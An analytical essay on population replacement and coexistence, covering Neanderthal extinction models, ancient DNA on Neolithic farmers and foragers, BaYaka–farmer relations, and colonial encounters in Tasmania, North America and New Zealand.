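Vaesen and colleagues asked whether Neanderthals could have died out without any competitors, even if they were exactly as able as modern humans. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, with ten runs for each set of conditions. Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50. Allee effects, the difficulties that people have in finding mates and helpers when there are few others around, were much more dangerous. The model represents them as:

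E = p₀N / (N + A)

E is the share of women who have a child in a given year, p₀ is what that share would be in a large population, N is the number of people, and A is how strongly a small population lowers the share. With p₀ at 0.33, women in a large population give birth about every three years. In a population of 1,000, an A of 301 lowered the share to 0.25, or one birth every four years, and the population died out in all ten simulation runs. Birth intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a four-year interval would not have been unusual.

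A small rise in deaths could also have driven Neanderthals to extinction. In the model from *Living on the edge*, a fall of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest children ends the population within 2,000 years. According to the study, violence or disease brought by modern humans is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Neanderthals lived so far apart that either would have caused only local losses.

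These models predict extinction almost too easily. Neanderthals had been few for more than 300,000 years, so small numbers alone do not explain why they disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that incoming bands of modern humans may have separated Neanderthal groups from each other, making mates harder to find even where there was enough food for everyone.

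Late Neanderthals may also have been more vulnerable than earlier ones. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, studied mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Twenty of 22 late Neanderthals belonged to a single lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France after a severe cold period. Its members then spread as far as Spain and the Caucasus, replacing most of the older lineages. Effective population size fell steeply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago. Modern humans were spreading through Europe at the time, so the fall fits competition with them as well as it fits a decline that would have happened without them.

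### Replacement by chance

Kolodny and Feldman showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage. In their model, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands, all of them Neanderthal at first. At each step one band dies out, and an offshoot of another band, chosen at random, takes its place. Occasionally the replacement is a band of modern humans from Africa instead. The modern share of Europe rises and falls by chance, but if modern humans die out there, more will come from Africa, whereas Neanderthals cannot come back. Replacement is therefore certain as long as migration goes only one way, regardless of which population is larger.

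When bands could migrate in both directions at the same rate, the odds in favour of the species with more bands were slightly less than the square of the ratio between the two populations. Twice as many bands gave odds of nearly four to one. The model also fits 12,000 years of overlap if the land held about 5,000 people in bands of 50 and each band's territory passed to another band at least once every 500 years or so.

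Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, find it implausible that modern humans replaced Neanderthals by chance. They simulated a line of 50 Neanderthal and 50 modern human bands, in which the species could replace each other only at the border between them. When both were equally likely to fill a vacancy at the border, each won about half the runs. When modern humans filled 52 per cent of the vacancies, they almost always won. If a band lasted 20 years, replacement by chance took at least 50,000 years, compared with about 10,000 when modern humans filled 55 per cent of the vacancies. Shultz and colleagues add that modern humans also replaced older human groups in Africa and the Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals in Asia. If the odds were even each time, the probability of modern humans winning all three times would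 be one in eight.

They also argue that one-way migration is a hidden advantage, because otherwise it is hard to see why only one species could enter the other's territory. This is not quite right, since more migrants can come from a larger continent even if they are no more capable than the people they meet. The time the chance explanation requires is a more serious problem for it, especially if the overlap in Europe was closer to 5,000 years than 12,000.

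### Dilution by interbreeding

Amadei and colleagues do without any advantage too, but in their model Neanderthals disappear by merging with the newcomers. It works as follows.

1. Neanderthals live in many separate tribes, each with a steady number of breeding adults.
2. Every 50 to 150 years, modern humans join a tribe and replace a fraction χ (chi) of those adults.
3. Everyone chooses partners regardless of ancestry, and ancestry makes no difference to how many children survive. The tribe mixes thoroughly before the next newcomers arrive.
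4. Each arrival leaves a fraction 1 − χ of the Neanderthal copies of any gene, so after j arrivals their share is (1 − χ)ʲ.
5. Everyone has two copies of a gene, so the share of people with two modern copies is [1 − (1 − χ)ʲ]². The replacement counts as complete when this reaches 99 per cent, by which time Neanderthal copies make up only 0.5 per cent of the total.

The table applies these formulas to newcomers who arrive every 50 years.

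| Newcomers per 100 breeding adults | Neanderthal share of genes after 5,000 years | Time until replacement is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 26,300 years |
| 2 | 13% | 13,100 years |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5,200 years |

Amadei and colleagues found that, across the intervals they considered, 0.8 to 8 newcomers per hundred would complete the replacement in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

The formula treats the modern population as practically unlimited, so newcomers never bring Neanderthal genes back. We can check this against the 2 per cent of Neanderthal DNA in living people. If two finite populations merged completely and ancestry made no difference to survival, the Neanderthal share of the genes would equal the Neanderthal share of the original population. A share of 2 per cent would therefore mean that modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by 49 to 1. But the share may have been 6 to 10 per cent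 soon after the interbreeding, before natural selection removed harmful Neanderthal genes, which would imply a ratio of between 9 and 16 to 1. Both results roughly match the population estimates, so the assumption of a very large source is reasonable. The assumption that ancestry made no difference is less secure, although selection against Neanderthal genes would have sped up their loss.

A short overlap does not rule out the model either, since five newcomers per hundred every 50 years would be enough. But newcomers would have had to keep arriving at that rate among scattered tribes across the Neanderthals' entire range.

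Neanderthal genomes are harder to reconcile with the model, which implies that the population's genes were already largely modern by 40,000 years ago. A Neanderthal from about that time, found in Vindija cave in Croatia, had only about 2 per cent modern ancestry, which a single arrival of two newcomers per hundred people would produce. A Neanderthal who lived in Siberia's Altai mountains about 120,000 years ago had more. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that the last recognisable Neanderthals belonged to rare, isolated groups. If so, something other than dilution must have ended those groups.

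Modern humans and Neanderthals did not mix freely, according to Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*. They simulated modern humans spreading across Europe and compared the results with 715 ancient genomes. Neanderthal ancestry among hunter-gatherers increases from southeast to northwest, as you would expect if the advancing groups kept meeting Neanderthals and occasionally having children with them. The simulations reproduced this pattern with strong barriers to interbreeding and no natural selection. The hunter-gatherers had 2.4 per cent Neanderthal ancestry on average, and the farmers who followed them into Europe had 2.1 per cent, with the same increase towards the northwest.

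### How much superior ability mattered

Dilution alone conflicts with the late Neanderthal genomes, and chance alone was probably too slow. The Neanderthals therefore seem to have been at some disadvantage, but it may have been small and may have come from their numbers rather than their abilities.

The disappearance of the Neanderthals is consistent with the claim that stronger groups displace weaker ones, since no separate Neanderthal population survives. But it is poor evidence that displacement results from a large gap in skill, because modern humans would have replaced them by filling just 52 of every 100 vacancies that both groups competed for. An advantage that small can decide the outcome when two groups' niches overlap heavily, and Neanderthals and modern humans hunted many of the same animals in the same places.

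Modern humans probably had a large, lasting advantage in numbers over Neanderthals, which is also a capability gap. Because this gap was between populations, one modern band need not have been stronger than one Neanderthal band, and nobody had to intend the Neanderthals' disappearance. Their own abilities may even have contributed to it. ASU Now's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* describes an earlier model of absorption by the archaeologist Michael Barton and others. Barton argues that Neanderthals' success in adapting to harsh conditions made them more vulnerable to disappearing into a larger population.

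Absorption preserved some of the Neanderthals' genes but not their independence. More than six billion people carry two per cent Neanderthal DNA, which adds up to the equivalent of over 120 million complete Neanderthal genomes, although many of the pieces are copies of each other. By the estimates that Vaesen and colleagues cite, at most about 70,000 Neanderthals were alive at any time in their last millennia, but they had communities of their own. The surviving genes show that some children of mixed parentage grew up and had children themselves, but not how the last Neanderthals lived or whether those who joined modern human bands did so willingly.

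## Hunter-gatherers and farmers in Neolithic Europe

Until about 8,500 years ago, everyone in Europe lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Then farmers from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, brought crops and livestock to southeastern Europe, and over the next few thousand years farming spread to most of the rest of the continent. Archaeologists call this period the Neolithic, or New Stone Age. Both the farmers and the hunter-gatherers, or foragers, were modern humans, so inborn differences in intelligence are not a serious explanation for what followed.

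The farmers' advantage was in numbers. *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* uses a density of about 0.6 people per square kilometre for early farmers in central Europe. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* gives 0.015 to 0.2 for ancient hunter-gatherers. By these figures, the same land supported between 3 and 40 times as many farmers as hunter-gatherers. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports a smaller difference of two to eight times as many people at farming sites. It also finds that early farming populations grew quickly and then often collapsed.

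Farmers did not necessarily live better than foragers. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* (Aoki, 2020) cites a comparison by the economist Samuel Bowles, who concluded that a better living from crops does not explain why foragers took up farming. Farming still gave the population as a whole an advantage because it fed more people per square kilometre.

*Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) reports that farmers' descendants mixed with local foragers across Europe between 6500 and 4000 BC, and that 70 to 100 per cent of the ancestry in most regions came from the farmers. Geneticists call this change a turnover of ancestry and often estimate it with a program called qpAdm. The program compares ancient people with likely source populations, such as the last foragers before farming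 and the early farmers of Anatolia, by measuring how much genetic history each shares with a set of more distant populations. A mixed person's results should fall between those of the two sources, in proportion to the mixture. If foragers score 10 on one measurement and farmers score 2, a score of 4.4 suggests 30 per cent forager ancestry, because 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4. The program finds the proportion that best fits all the measurements together.

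As with the Neanderthals, a merger with a much larger population could produce a turnover of 80 per cent without 80 per cent of the foragers dying. Five farmers to every forager would have been enough. But the first farmers mixed little with the people they met. Martin Richards, one of Olalde's co-authors, writes in Live Science's *'More advanced' farming women married hunter-gatherer men in Europe* that farming communities had only about 10 per cent forager ancestry at first. One or two thousand years later, that share had risen to 30 to 40 per cent in some regions, so many foragers must have survived the farmers' arrival.

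### The Rhine–Meuse wetlands

Farmers reached the south of what is now the Netherlands around 5500 BC and settled on loess, a fertile soil laid down by wind. The land to the north was made up of rivers, peat bogs, dunes and coast. The people there lived mostly by hunting, fishing and gathering, and later also did some farming.

Olalde and colleagues analysed DNA from 112 people who lived in and around this region between 8500 and 1700 BC. In the earliest communities with some farming, between 4400 and 3800 BC, a mother and daughter from Nieuwegein were entirely of forager descent, while the others had 37 to 84 per cent forager ancestry. That share then settled at 40 to 50 per cent and stayed high until about 2500 BC, some three thousand years longer than in most of Europe.

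The farmer ancestry came mainly from women. Men inherit the Y chromosome from their fathers, and all 43 men from the earlier farming periods with usable lineages in Olalde and colleagues' study had Y chromosomes typical of foragers. But 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages, which pass through mothers, came from farmers. Farmer ancestry was also higher on the X chromosome than on the chromosomes that both sexes carry in equal number. You would expect this if more of the farmer ancestors were women, because women have two X chromosomes and men have one.

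Farmer women alone could roughly account for the mixture if they joined the foragers over many generations. If they had joined only once and become 70 per cent of the mothers, the next generation would have had 35 per cent farmer ancestry, well below the 50 to 60 per cent in most of these communities. But if a few women joined in every generation, their sons would also have passed on farmer genes, along with a forager Y chromosome. The forager share of the whole genome would then be roughly the square root of the forager share of mitochondrial lineages. That share is 21/71, and its square root is 0.54, which leaves 46 per cent farmer ancestry. This is close to the observed level, and Olalde and colleagues note that they may have missed some lineages that farmers brought.

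Foragers had apparently taken in farmer women over many generations, and these women probably brought knowledge of farming with them. Richards points out that many archaeologists had expected the opposite, with forager women "marrying up" into farming communities. He also thinks marrying farmer women may have saved the foragers, who would otherwise probably have died out once farming predominated. This is a guess that the DNA cannot confirm.

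The wetlands probably protected these communities. They were poor land for the farmers' crops but had plenty of fish and game, so the two groups' niches overlapped little. Farmers had less reason to want the wetlands and could not have lived there in their usual numbers. Another farming people later settled the sandy uplands to the northeast, where archaeologists have found no trace of earlier inhabitants.

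Foragers also survived beside the lower Dnipro river in Ukraine, living largely on fish and other aquatic food. Mattila, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, found more than 4,000 years of genetic continuity there, while newcomers replaced most of the ancestry in Poland and Romania. However, farming was present in Europe for only about the last 2,300 of those years.

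The wetland communities kept their own settlements, customs and paternal lineages for many centuries beside a larger farming population. This makes them a good candidate for an exception to the claim that the strong must either eliminate or subjugate the weak. A defender of the claim could reply that the farmers had no advantage in the marsh, so they could never have taken it. Even so, the case shows that a large advantage in one environment may be of little use in another.

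### The Bell Beaker people

Around 3000 BC another population began to spread across Europe from the east. Archaeologists call its culture Corded Ware, after the cord marks on its pots, and much of its ancestry came from herders on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas. The wetland people adopted the pots but not the burial customs. Olalde and colleagues studied the DNA of three people from this period. One had no steppe ancestry, and the other two had only 12 to 16 per cent Corded Ware ancestry.

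This changed after about 2500 BC with the Bell Beaker people. All 13 individuals from the region whose DNA was studied had mostly Corded Ware ancestry, and the newcomers' ancestry had replaced 82 to 87 per cent of the local ancestry. This time the newcomers included women as well as men.

It is unclear why the wetlands stopped protecting their inhabitants. People there had begun to use a simple plough around 3000 BC and to rely more on farming, which may have made the land more attractive to outsiders or its inhabitants more like their neighbours. The last of the earlier skeletons and the first Bell Beaker ones may also be several centuries apart, so the change may have been gradual. The group had lived beside farmers for some three thousand years before a different people replaced most of its ancestry in the region.

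Bell Beaker people from the same region then crossed to Britain. By the Early Bronze Age, about 92 per cent of British ancestry came from this Rhine–Meuse population, and at most 8 per cent, possibly none, came from Britain's earlier inhabitants.

Those earlier inhabitants, who had built Stonehenge, were farmers. One farming people therefore replaced another in one of the most complete turnovers in European prehistory, so it is hard to infer a gap in food production from the size of a turnover. The earlier British farmers cremated their dead, which destroys DNA, so nobody knows whether they vanished quickly or lived beside the newcomers for generations. People kept using monuments such as Stonehenge and Avebury for some time after the Bell Beaker people arrived, which suggests some contact. Olalde and colleagues do not know what set off the migration.

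### Foragers behind the farming front

Foragers survived for a long time in other places that farmers had settled. Fernandes, Strapagiel and colleagues (2018), in *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland*, studied 17 people from Kuyavia, a region that farmers had reached around 5400 BC. One woman, who lived among farmers around 4300 BC, had only forager ancestry. Another had about two-thirds. The share of forager ancestry in farming communities kept rising for many centuries, so separate groups of foragers must have survived in the area or moved in from elsewhere.

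Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, found a similar rise in mixing along the farmers' route from Anatolia through the Balkans to central Europe. They simulated both populations on a map divided into squares 100 kilometres across and compared the results with the DNA of 51 farmers and 16 hunter-gatherers. In the best-fitting of six scenarios, there was no mixing when farmers arrived in an area, but it increased over time until about 5 per cent of contacts led to mixing. The increase lasted an estimated 1,750 years, with a plausible range of 50 to 3,400.

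Tsoupas and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which this low rate of mixing, repeated at each stage of the farmers' advance, produced 50 per cent forager ancestry. Their own model allows foragers to join farming populations but doesn't allow farmers to join forager populations, so it could not have detected what happened in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands.

Aoki, by contrast, built a model to find out when foragers persist after the farming front has passed. In this wave-of-advance model, a population grows, spreads into neighbouring land and grows again there, so its edge moves forward at a steady speed. The three populations are immigrant farmers (F), foragers who have converted to farming (C) and remaining foragers (H).

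∂F/∂t = D ∂²F/∂x² + r₁F [1 − (F + C)/K − wH/L]

∂C/∂t = D ∂²C/∂x² + r₂C [1 − (F + C)/K − pH/L] + e(F + C)H

∂H/∂t = D ∂²H/∂x² + r₃H [1 − H/L − q(F + C)/K] − e(F + C)H

These are the Lotka–Volterra competition equations with movement and conversion added. At each place x, the terms with D describe people moving from crowded places to emptier ones. The growth rates are r₁, r₂ and r₃, and the land can support K farmers or L foragers. The parameters w and p set how strongly competition from foragers holds back immigrant farmers and converts, respectively. The share of the foragers' room that a full population of farmers takes up is q. The last term moves foragers into the converted population at a rate e when they meet farmers.

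When a few foragers remain in an area full of farmers, their growth rate per person is r₃(1 − q − g), where g = eK/r₃ is the ratio of the conversion rate to the foragers' own growth rate. They can recover only if q + g is less than 1. Ecologists use the same test for competing species, checking whether a species can grow when rare, but here the test also includes g because foragers can disappear by becoming farmers.

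In one of Aoki's examples, the land supports 15 times as many farmers as foragers, q is 0.1 and g is 0.15. Behind the front, the foragers settle at 81 per cent of their original numbers, even though farmers outnumber them by 14 to 1. With the same competition, conversion would have to be six times as fast to eliminate them. Foragers can therefore persist alongside far more numerous farmers if the farmers take little of what the foragers need and few foragers take up farming.

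Immigrant farmers can advance only if w is less than 1, and competition from foragers slows them down. With w at 0.3, the front moves about 16 per cent more slowly than it would through empty land. Immigrants outnumber converts at the front only if foragers compete substantially more with converts than with immigrants. Aoki suggests that converts may have encroached on the resources of people still foraging and met more opposition from them, but leaves the question open.

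Estimates by Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that most foragers along the central European route were less secure than those in Aoki's example. Farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers, and each took up about a fifth as much room. Multiplying these gives a q of about 1, so a full population of farmers would have left the foragers no room to recover, even without conversion. But q could be as low as about 0.5 or as high as 2.3. A value near 1 would fit the evidence well, because foragers close to the threshold decline slowly and can live beside farmers for many centuries before they disappear.

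### Violence, consent and status

Ancient DNA shows which groups left descendants in a place, and sometimes whether those descendants came from a group's men or its women. In the Rhine–Meuse wetlands, the persistence of forager Y chromosomes is strong evidence against a conquest in which farmer men killed or displaced the local men and had children with local women. The Bell Beaker migration included women as well as men, so it was not just a series of raids by male warriors.

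But a group's ancestry can shrink because its members are killed, starve, fall ill or have fewer children than their neighbours, and the later DNA may look the same in each case, so evidence of killing has to come from injured skeletons and mass graves. Archaeologists have found massacre sites and mass graves from a crisis among central European farmers around 5000 BC, but these do not in themselves show that foragers were involved.

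DNA also cannot show whether the farmer women in the wetlands chose to move there. Their families may have arranged marriages to seal a trading alliance, or foragers may have captured them. Sometimes it is not clear which group joined the other. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* (González-Fortes, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a woman who lived in Romania about 5,400 years ago and had 62 per cent forager ancestry. The researchers could not tell whether foragers had joined a farming community or a few farmers had joined foragers.

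Contact between hunter-gatherers and farmers can leave no genetic trace. Ancient Herald's *6,000-year-old Danish hunter-gatherer lived through the arrival of the first farmers* (2026) reports on a man from the island of Sejerø who died around 3800 BC, about a century after farming reached nearby Zealand. His ancestry was entirely local, but his teeth show that he switched from seafood to food from the land as a teenager. The archaeologists who studied him think the new food probably came from farmers, but no one knows whether he traded for it, worked for it or stole it.

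A person's rank is equally hard to infer from ancestry. Spinney's *When the First Farmers Arrived in Europe, Inequality Evolved* describes foragers as pushed to the margins socially as well as geographically. Someone with half forager ancestry could have been a chief's child or a servant's, and only graves, diet and belongings can help show which.

### Foragers and farmers in the Congo Basin

In central Africa, researchers can observe how foragers and farmers live together. About 900,000 people from foraging groups live in nine countries there, according to *Social ties in the Congo Basin* (Boyette, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2022). Their ancestors probably first met farmers between 2,500 and 5,000 years ago, when people speaking Bantu languages moved into the forest, according to *Intergroup Cooperation in Shotgun Hunting Among BaYaka Foragers and Yambe Farmers*. Today's foragers use metal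 tools, grow some crops and sell goods in markets, so they don't live as Stone Age foragers did. But they have remained separate peoples throughout this long contact.

The newcomers needed the foragers' knowledge of the forest, and the foragers wanted iron and crops. Along the Motaba river in the Republic of the Congo, BaYaka foragers still supply farmers with game, honey, nuts and palm wine, and work in their gardens, in return for iron, salt, clothes and produce. *Dyadic inter-group cooperation in shotgun hunting activities in a Congo Basin village* reports that in one village the BaYaka also received alcohol for their work, but rarely cash.

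*The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) describes how such exchanges work between the BaYaka and the Bandongo, who fish and farm. BaYaka and Bandongo families treat each other as relatives, with duties at births and funerals. The two peoples inherit overlapping areas of forest and manage them together. Disputes over debts or unfair shares go to village councils or to healing ceremonies led by traditional doctors.

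The terms often favour the farmers, who usually own the shotguns and hire BaYaka men to do the hunting. The hunter typically gets the head, tail and entrails, plus an agreed gift such as a headlamp, while the farmer can sell the rest at a profit of 1,000 per cent or more on each bullet. The hunter also risks prison if the species is protected. Some hunters compensate by keeping an animal and telling the gun's owner that they missed.

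Contact has also changed the foragers' culture. Most of their ancestors gave up their own languages for those of the Bantu-speaking migrants, keeping only some of their old words for the forest. The languages they adopted then changed separately from the farmers' languages, and today no foraging group speaks the same language as the farmers it deals with.

Researchers disagree about how to describe the relationship between foragers and farmers. Some emphasise exploitation, others solidarity against outsiders, and others the foragers' skill in getting what they want from farmers. All three views are compatible with what happens along the Motaba. Of the terms used for other weaker groups, "dependence" probably fits the BaYaka best, because they run much of their own lives but rely on farmers for important goods.

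Foragers' best protection against bad terms from farmers is that they can leave. Boyette and colleagues report that foragers have long responded to exploitation by moving deeper into the forest or finding other farmers to trade with. One BaYaka family planted a garden almost ten kilometres from the village so that it could spend months away and still have crops to eat. Logging is now reducing the area of forest that foragers can use, and game may become scarcer. Boyette and colleagues warn that this could turn cooperation over hunting into exploitation, because hunters who cannot live off the forest have less power to refuse a farmer's terms.

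## European expansion and the peoples it met, 1500 to 1900

Between 1500 and 1900, European states and settlers took control of most of the world's land. They had ocean-going ships, firearms and governments that could pay for distant wars. Many of the peoples they met had none of these, but the results varied widely. In Tasmania, the Aboriginal population fell from thousands to a few hundred within thirty years of the first official British settlement. Around Hudson Bay, Native hunters traded with an English company for two centuries and stayed on their land. Māori lost most of their land in New Zealand but survived as a people and gained seats in its parliament. African states kept Europeans out of most of the tropical interior until the late nineteenth century.

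Britain was a leading colonial power in all four regions, so differences among the Europeans explain only part of this. The peoples they met differed in numbers, weapons and resistance to disease, and the British wanted different things from them.

### Tasmania

The Aboriginal Tasmanians, or palawa, lived by hunting and gathering. British sealers occupied some of the offshore islands in the late 1790s, and the government sent its first settlers to Tasmania in 1803. Clements estimates in *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (2013) that there were about 3,500 palawa when the first 49 colonists landed. By 1824 about 1,000 remained in the eastern half of the island, while the colonists numbered 12,313. The two sides then fought the Black War, a seven-year series of ambushes in which palawa attacked huts by day and colonists attacked camps by night. The palawa killed or wounded at least 450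 colonists, but by 1832 only Europeans lived in the east.

Few colonists went inland in the early years, but sheep farming drew them there. The palawa regularly burned the bush to keep grassland open for game, and this grassland made excellent pasture. After 1815 the Crown granted much of it to free settlers with capital, who soon switched from producing mutton for the colony to producing fine wool for London. The settlers had little need for palawa workers because the government supplied convicts, at least 73,500 of them in the colony's first fifty years. The palawa therefore held land that the settlers wanted and had almost nothing to sell them. They also had no rival empire to supply them with weapons.

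Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, tried to separate the causes of the palawa population's collapse. They identified at least 311 palawa alive in January 1831 and worked backwards from that number. In their simplest model, an original population of 100 falls to 8 in three steps.

1. Sexually transmitted diseases, which sealers introduced, make many women infertile. The population falls to 70.
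2. Lung infections reduce it to 43. In five recorded outbreaks between 1829 and 1833, such infections killed 27 per cent of the palawa exposed to them.
3. Killing, hunger and the other effects of losing land reduce it to 8.

If 311 people were 8.08 per cent of the original population, that population was about 3,850. The second step seems to contain an error, because it subtracts 27 from 70 instead of removing 27 per cent of the remaining 70. Correcting this, and letting the third step remove the same proportion as before, lowers the estimate to about 3,200. But the model also leaves out scabies, a skin disease that can lead to worse infections. Including it, and allowing for survivors missing from the records, gives estimates of up to 12,106.

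If four palawa died for each of the 200 or so colonists killed, colonists killed about 800 palawa. That is 21 per cent of Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's lowest population estimate and 7 per cent of their highest. Disease, hunger and infertility would account for most of the remaining decline, but the loss of land made these worse, since hungry people resist infection less well. Smallpox, which devastated many other peoples, apparently never reached Tasmania.

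Attempts to help the palawa, the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, came late and achieved little. In 1830 the colonial government sent more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts to sweep the settled districts for them. Meanwhile George Augustus Robinson, a devout Hobart builder, travelled with palawa envoys and persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The government exiled them to Flinders Island and gave them rations and medical care, but 161 people died there between 1832 and 1841, and only seven children born on the island lived to their first birthday. Thousands of Tasmanians today identify as Aboriginal, and many descend from palawa women who lived with sealers.

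### The fur trade and removal in North America

European hatters wanted beaver wool because it makes a strong, waterproof felt. The best pelts came from places with severe winters, where few Europeans wanted to farm. The Hudson's Bay Company, which the English crown chartered in 1670, built posts on the shore of Hudson Bay and waited for Native traders to bring furs.

The economic historians Carlos and Lewis describe this exchange as voluntary. Native customers largely decided the kind and quality of goods the company stocked. At York Factory, its largest post, they spent 44 per cent of their 1740 earnings on guns, knives and other equipment, and 24 per cent on tobacco and alcohol. Native traders also strengthened their position by playing the French and English off against each other. After a French trader entered the region in 1732, the price of furs at another post, Fort Albany, rose from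 about 70 to 81 on Carlos and Lewis's index.

They lost much of this advantage when the company merged with its main rival in 1821. The company also paid in goods until the late nineteenth century, as eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* explains, so hunters could not spend their earnings at another shop.

Higher prices also led hunters to kill too many beaver. Carlos and Lewis model the yearly change in the beaver population as

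ΔX = aX − bX² − H

where X is the number of beaver, H is the harvest, and a and b describe how fast the animals multiply and how much crowding slows them. The largest harvest that hunters can take year after year comes from a population half as big as the land could support. In Carlos and Lewis's simulations, beaver numbers stayed near that level until the 1730s and then fell to about half of it, where the sustainable harvest is only three-quarters as large. Fort Albany took in about 19,000 pelts a year between 1700 and 1720, but only 3,600 in 1770. The hunters were losing what made them valuable to the company long before settlers wanted their land.

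Farther south, Native nations were also valuable as military allies. Commonplace's *Indian Treaties Redux* notes that peoples such as the Iroquois still had great power in colonial treaty negotiations. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the colonial powers signed treaties because they could not defeat these nations in war. Britain then drove France out of Canada, and after the War of 1812 it stopped backing Native resistance to the United States. This left Native nations without an imperial ally while settlers kept arriving.

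The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* summarises Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney's economic explanation of why American settlers turned from treaties with Native Americans to war. They argue that both sides usually preferred negotiating to fighting, but that fighting became more attractive to settlers when the army took it over. Until the 1840s, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The standing army that grew out of the Mexican War then did the fighting at taxpayers' expense. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years.

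The number of treaties, however, is a poor measure of how secure Native nations were. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that buyers had paid some $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century, but American negotiators often obtained consent by fraud or threats. Spirling (2012), in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, analysed the wording of almost 600 treaties and related documents. He found that their terms grew harsher over the nineteenth century as American power grew, and that Congress's decision to end treaty-making in 1871 made little difference.

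The removal of the Cherokee shows how little protection a treaty could give. By the end of the 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, but planters wanted their land for cotton. Missionaries and their supporters campaigned against the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97. When Georgia jailed the missionary Samuel Worcester for living among the Cherokee without a state licence, the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling. A small Cherokee faction then signed a treaty agreeing to leave, against the wishes of most of the nation. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 died.

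The federal government sometimes tried to restrain settlers. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Native nations, but more kept coming. Voters who wanted land had more influence on Congress than Native people, most of whom could not vote.

Disease killed a great many Native people in North America. Estimates of the population north of Mexico before contact run from about 2 million to well over 7 million, and the 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native people in the United States. Trade could spread infection. In 1837 a fur company's steamboat carried smallpox up the Missouri, and the epidemic killed around nine in ten of the Mandan, a farming and trading people. Epidemics made conquest easier, but they do not explain forced removal, since the Cherokee were numerous enough to fill the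 land that Georgia wanted.

### Māori and the Crown

Māori had been farming, fishing and building fortified villages in New Zealand for about five centuries when James Cook arrived in 1769, and they probably numbered around 100,000. The first Europeans to stay came for seals, whales, timber and flax, and Māori sold them food and flax in return for muskets. Northern tribes armed themselves first and attacked their old enemies, who then had to buy guns to survive. These Musket Wars killed perhaps 20,000 people, far more than died in later fighting against the British. In 1835 Māori with guns also invaded the Chatham Islands and killed or enslaved the Moriori, a related people who had renounced war. A census in 1896 counted 20 Moriori there.

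By 1840 there were about 2,000 Europeans in New Zealand and perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of them armed. Conquest would have been difficult, and opinion in London was against it. Three years earlier, a parliamentary committee had condemned the treatment of native peoples in British colonies, including Tasmania. Missionaries helped persuade more than 500 chiefs to sign the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English text, the chiefs gave up sovereignty to the Crown. In the Māori text, which most of them signed, they granted the Crown *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept full chieftainship over their lands and treasures. Both texts gave the Crown the first right to buy any land the chiefs chose to sell.

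For the next two decades, Māori supplied much of the settlers' food. Tribes in the Waikato, south of Auckland, grew wheat, built flour mills and shipped produce to the town. But settlers wanted more land, and many Māori had stopped selling. In the late 1850s, several tribes united under a Māori king to keep the land they still had. British troops invaded the Waikato in 1863, and the colonial government later confiscated about 1.2 million hectares there and in other districts, some of it from tribes that had not fought. The government eventually returned or paid for part of this land.

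The conquest of New Zealand was expensive and incomplete. Britain had more than 10,000 soldiers there by 1864, and Māori earthworks held up well against artillery. Some tribes fought on the government's side, often because of old rivalries or to protect their own land. Ministers in London grew tired of paying for the settlers' war and had withdrawn the troops by 1870. The Māori king's supporters kept the government out of a large inland district until the early 1880s. The army had not secured all the land settlers wanted, but a new land court made Māori land easier to buy by replacing tribal ownership with individual titles. By the early 1890s Māori held only about a sixth of the country.

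| Year | Māori | Everyone else | Māori share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1849 (estimate) | 67,000 | 19,543 | 77% |
| 1881 | 44,097 | 489,933 | 8% |
| 1896 | 42,113 | 701,101 | 6% |
| 2023 | 978,246 | about 4 million | 20% |

The 1896 figure includes 2,259 people of mixed descent whom officials had counted with the Europeans, and the 2023 figure covers everyone who reported Māori descent. The wars with the British killed roughly 2,000 Māori, equal to about 8 per cent of the fall in population between 1849 and 1896. Measles, influenza, tuberculosis and other diseases caused most of the decline, though poverty and the loss of land made them deadlier. The Māori population began to recover around 1900 as immunity increased.

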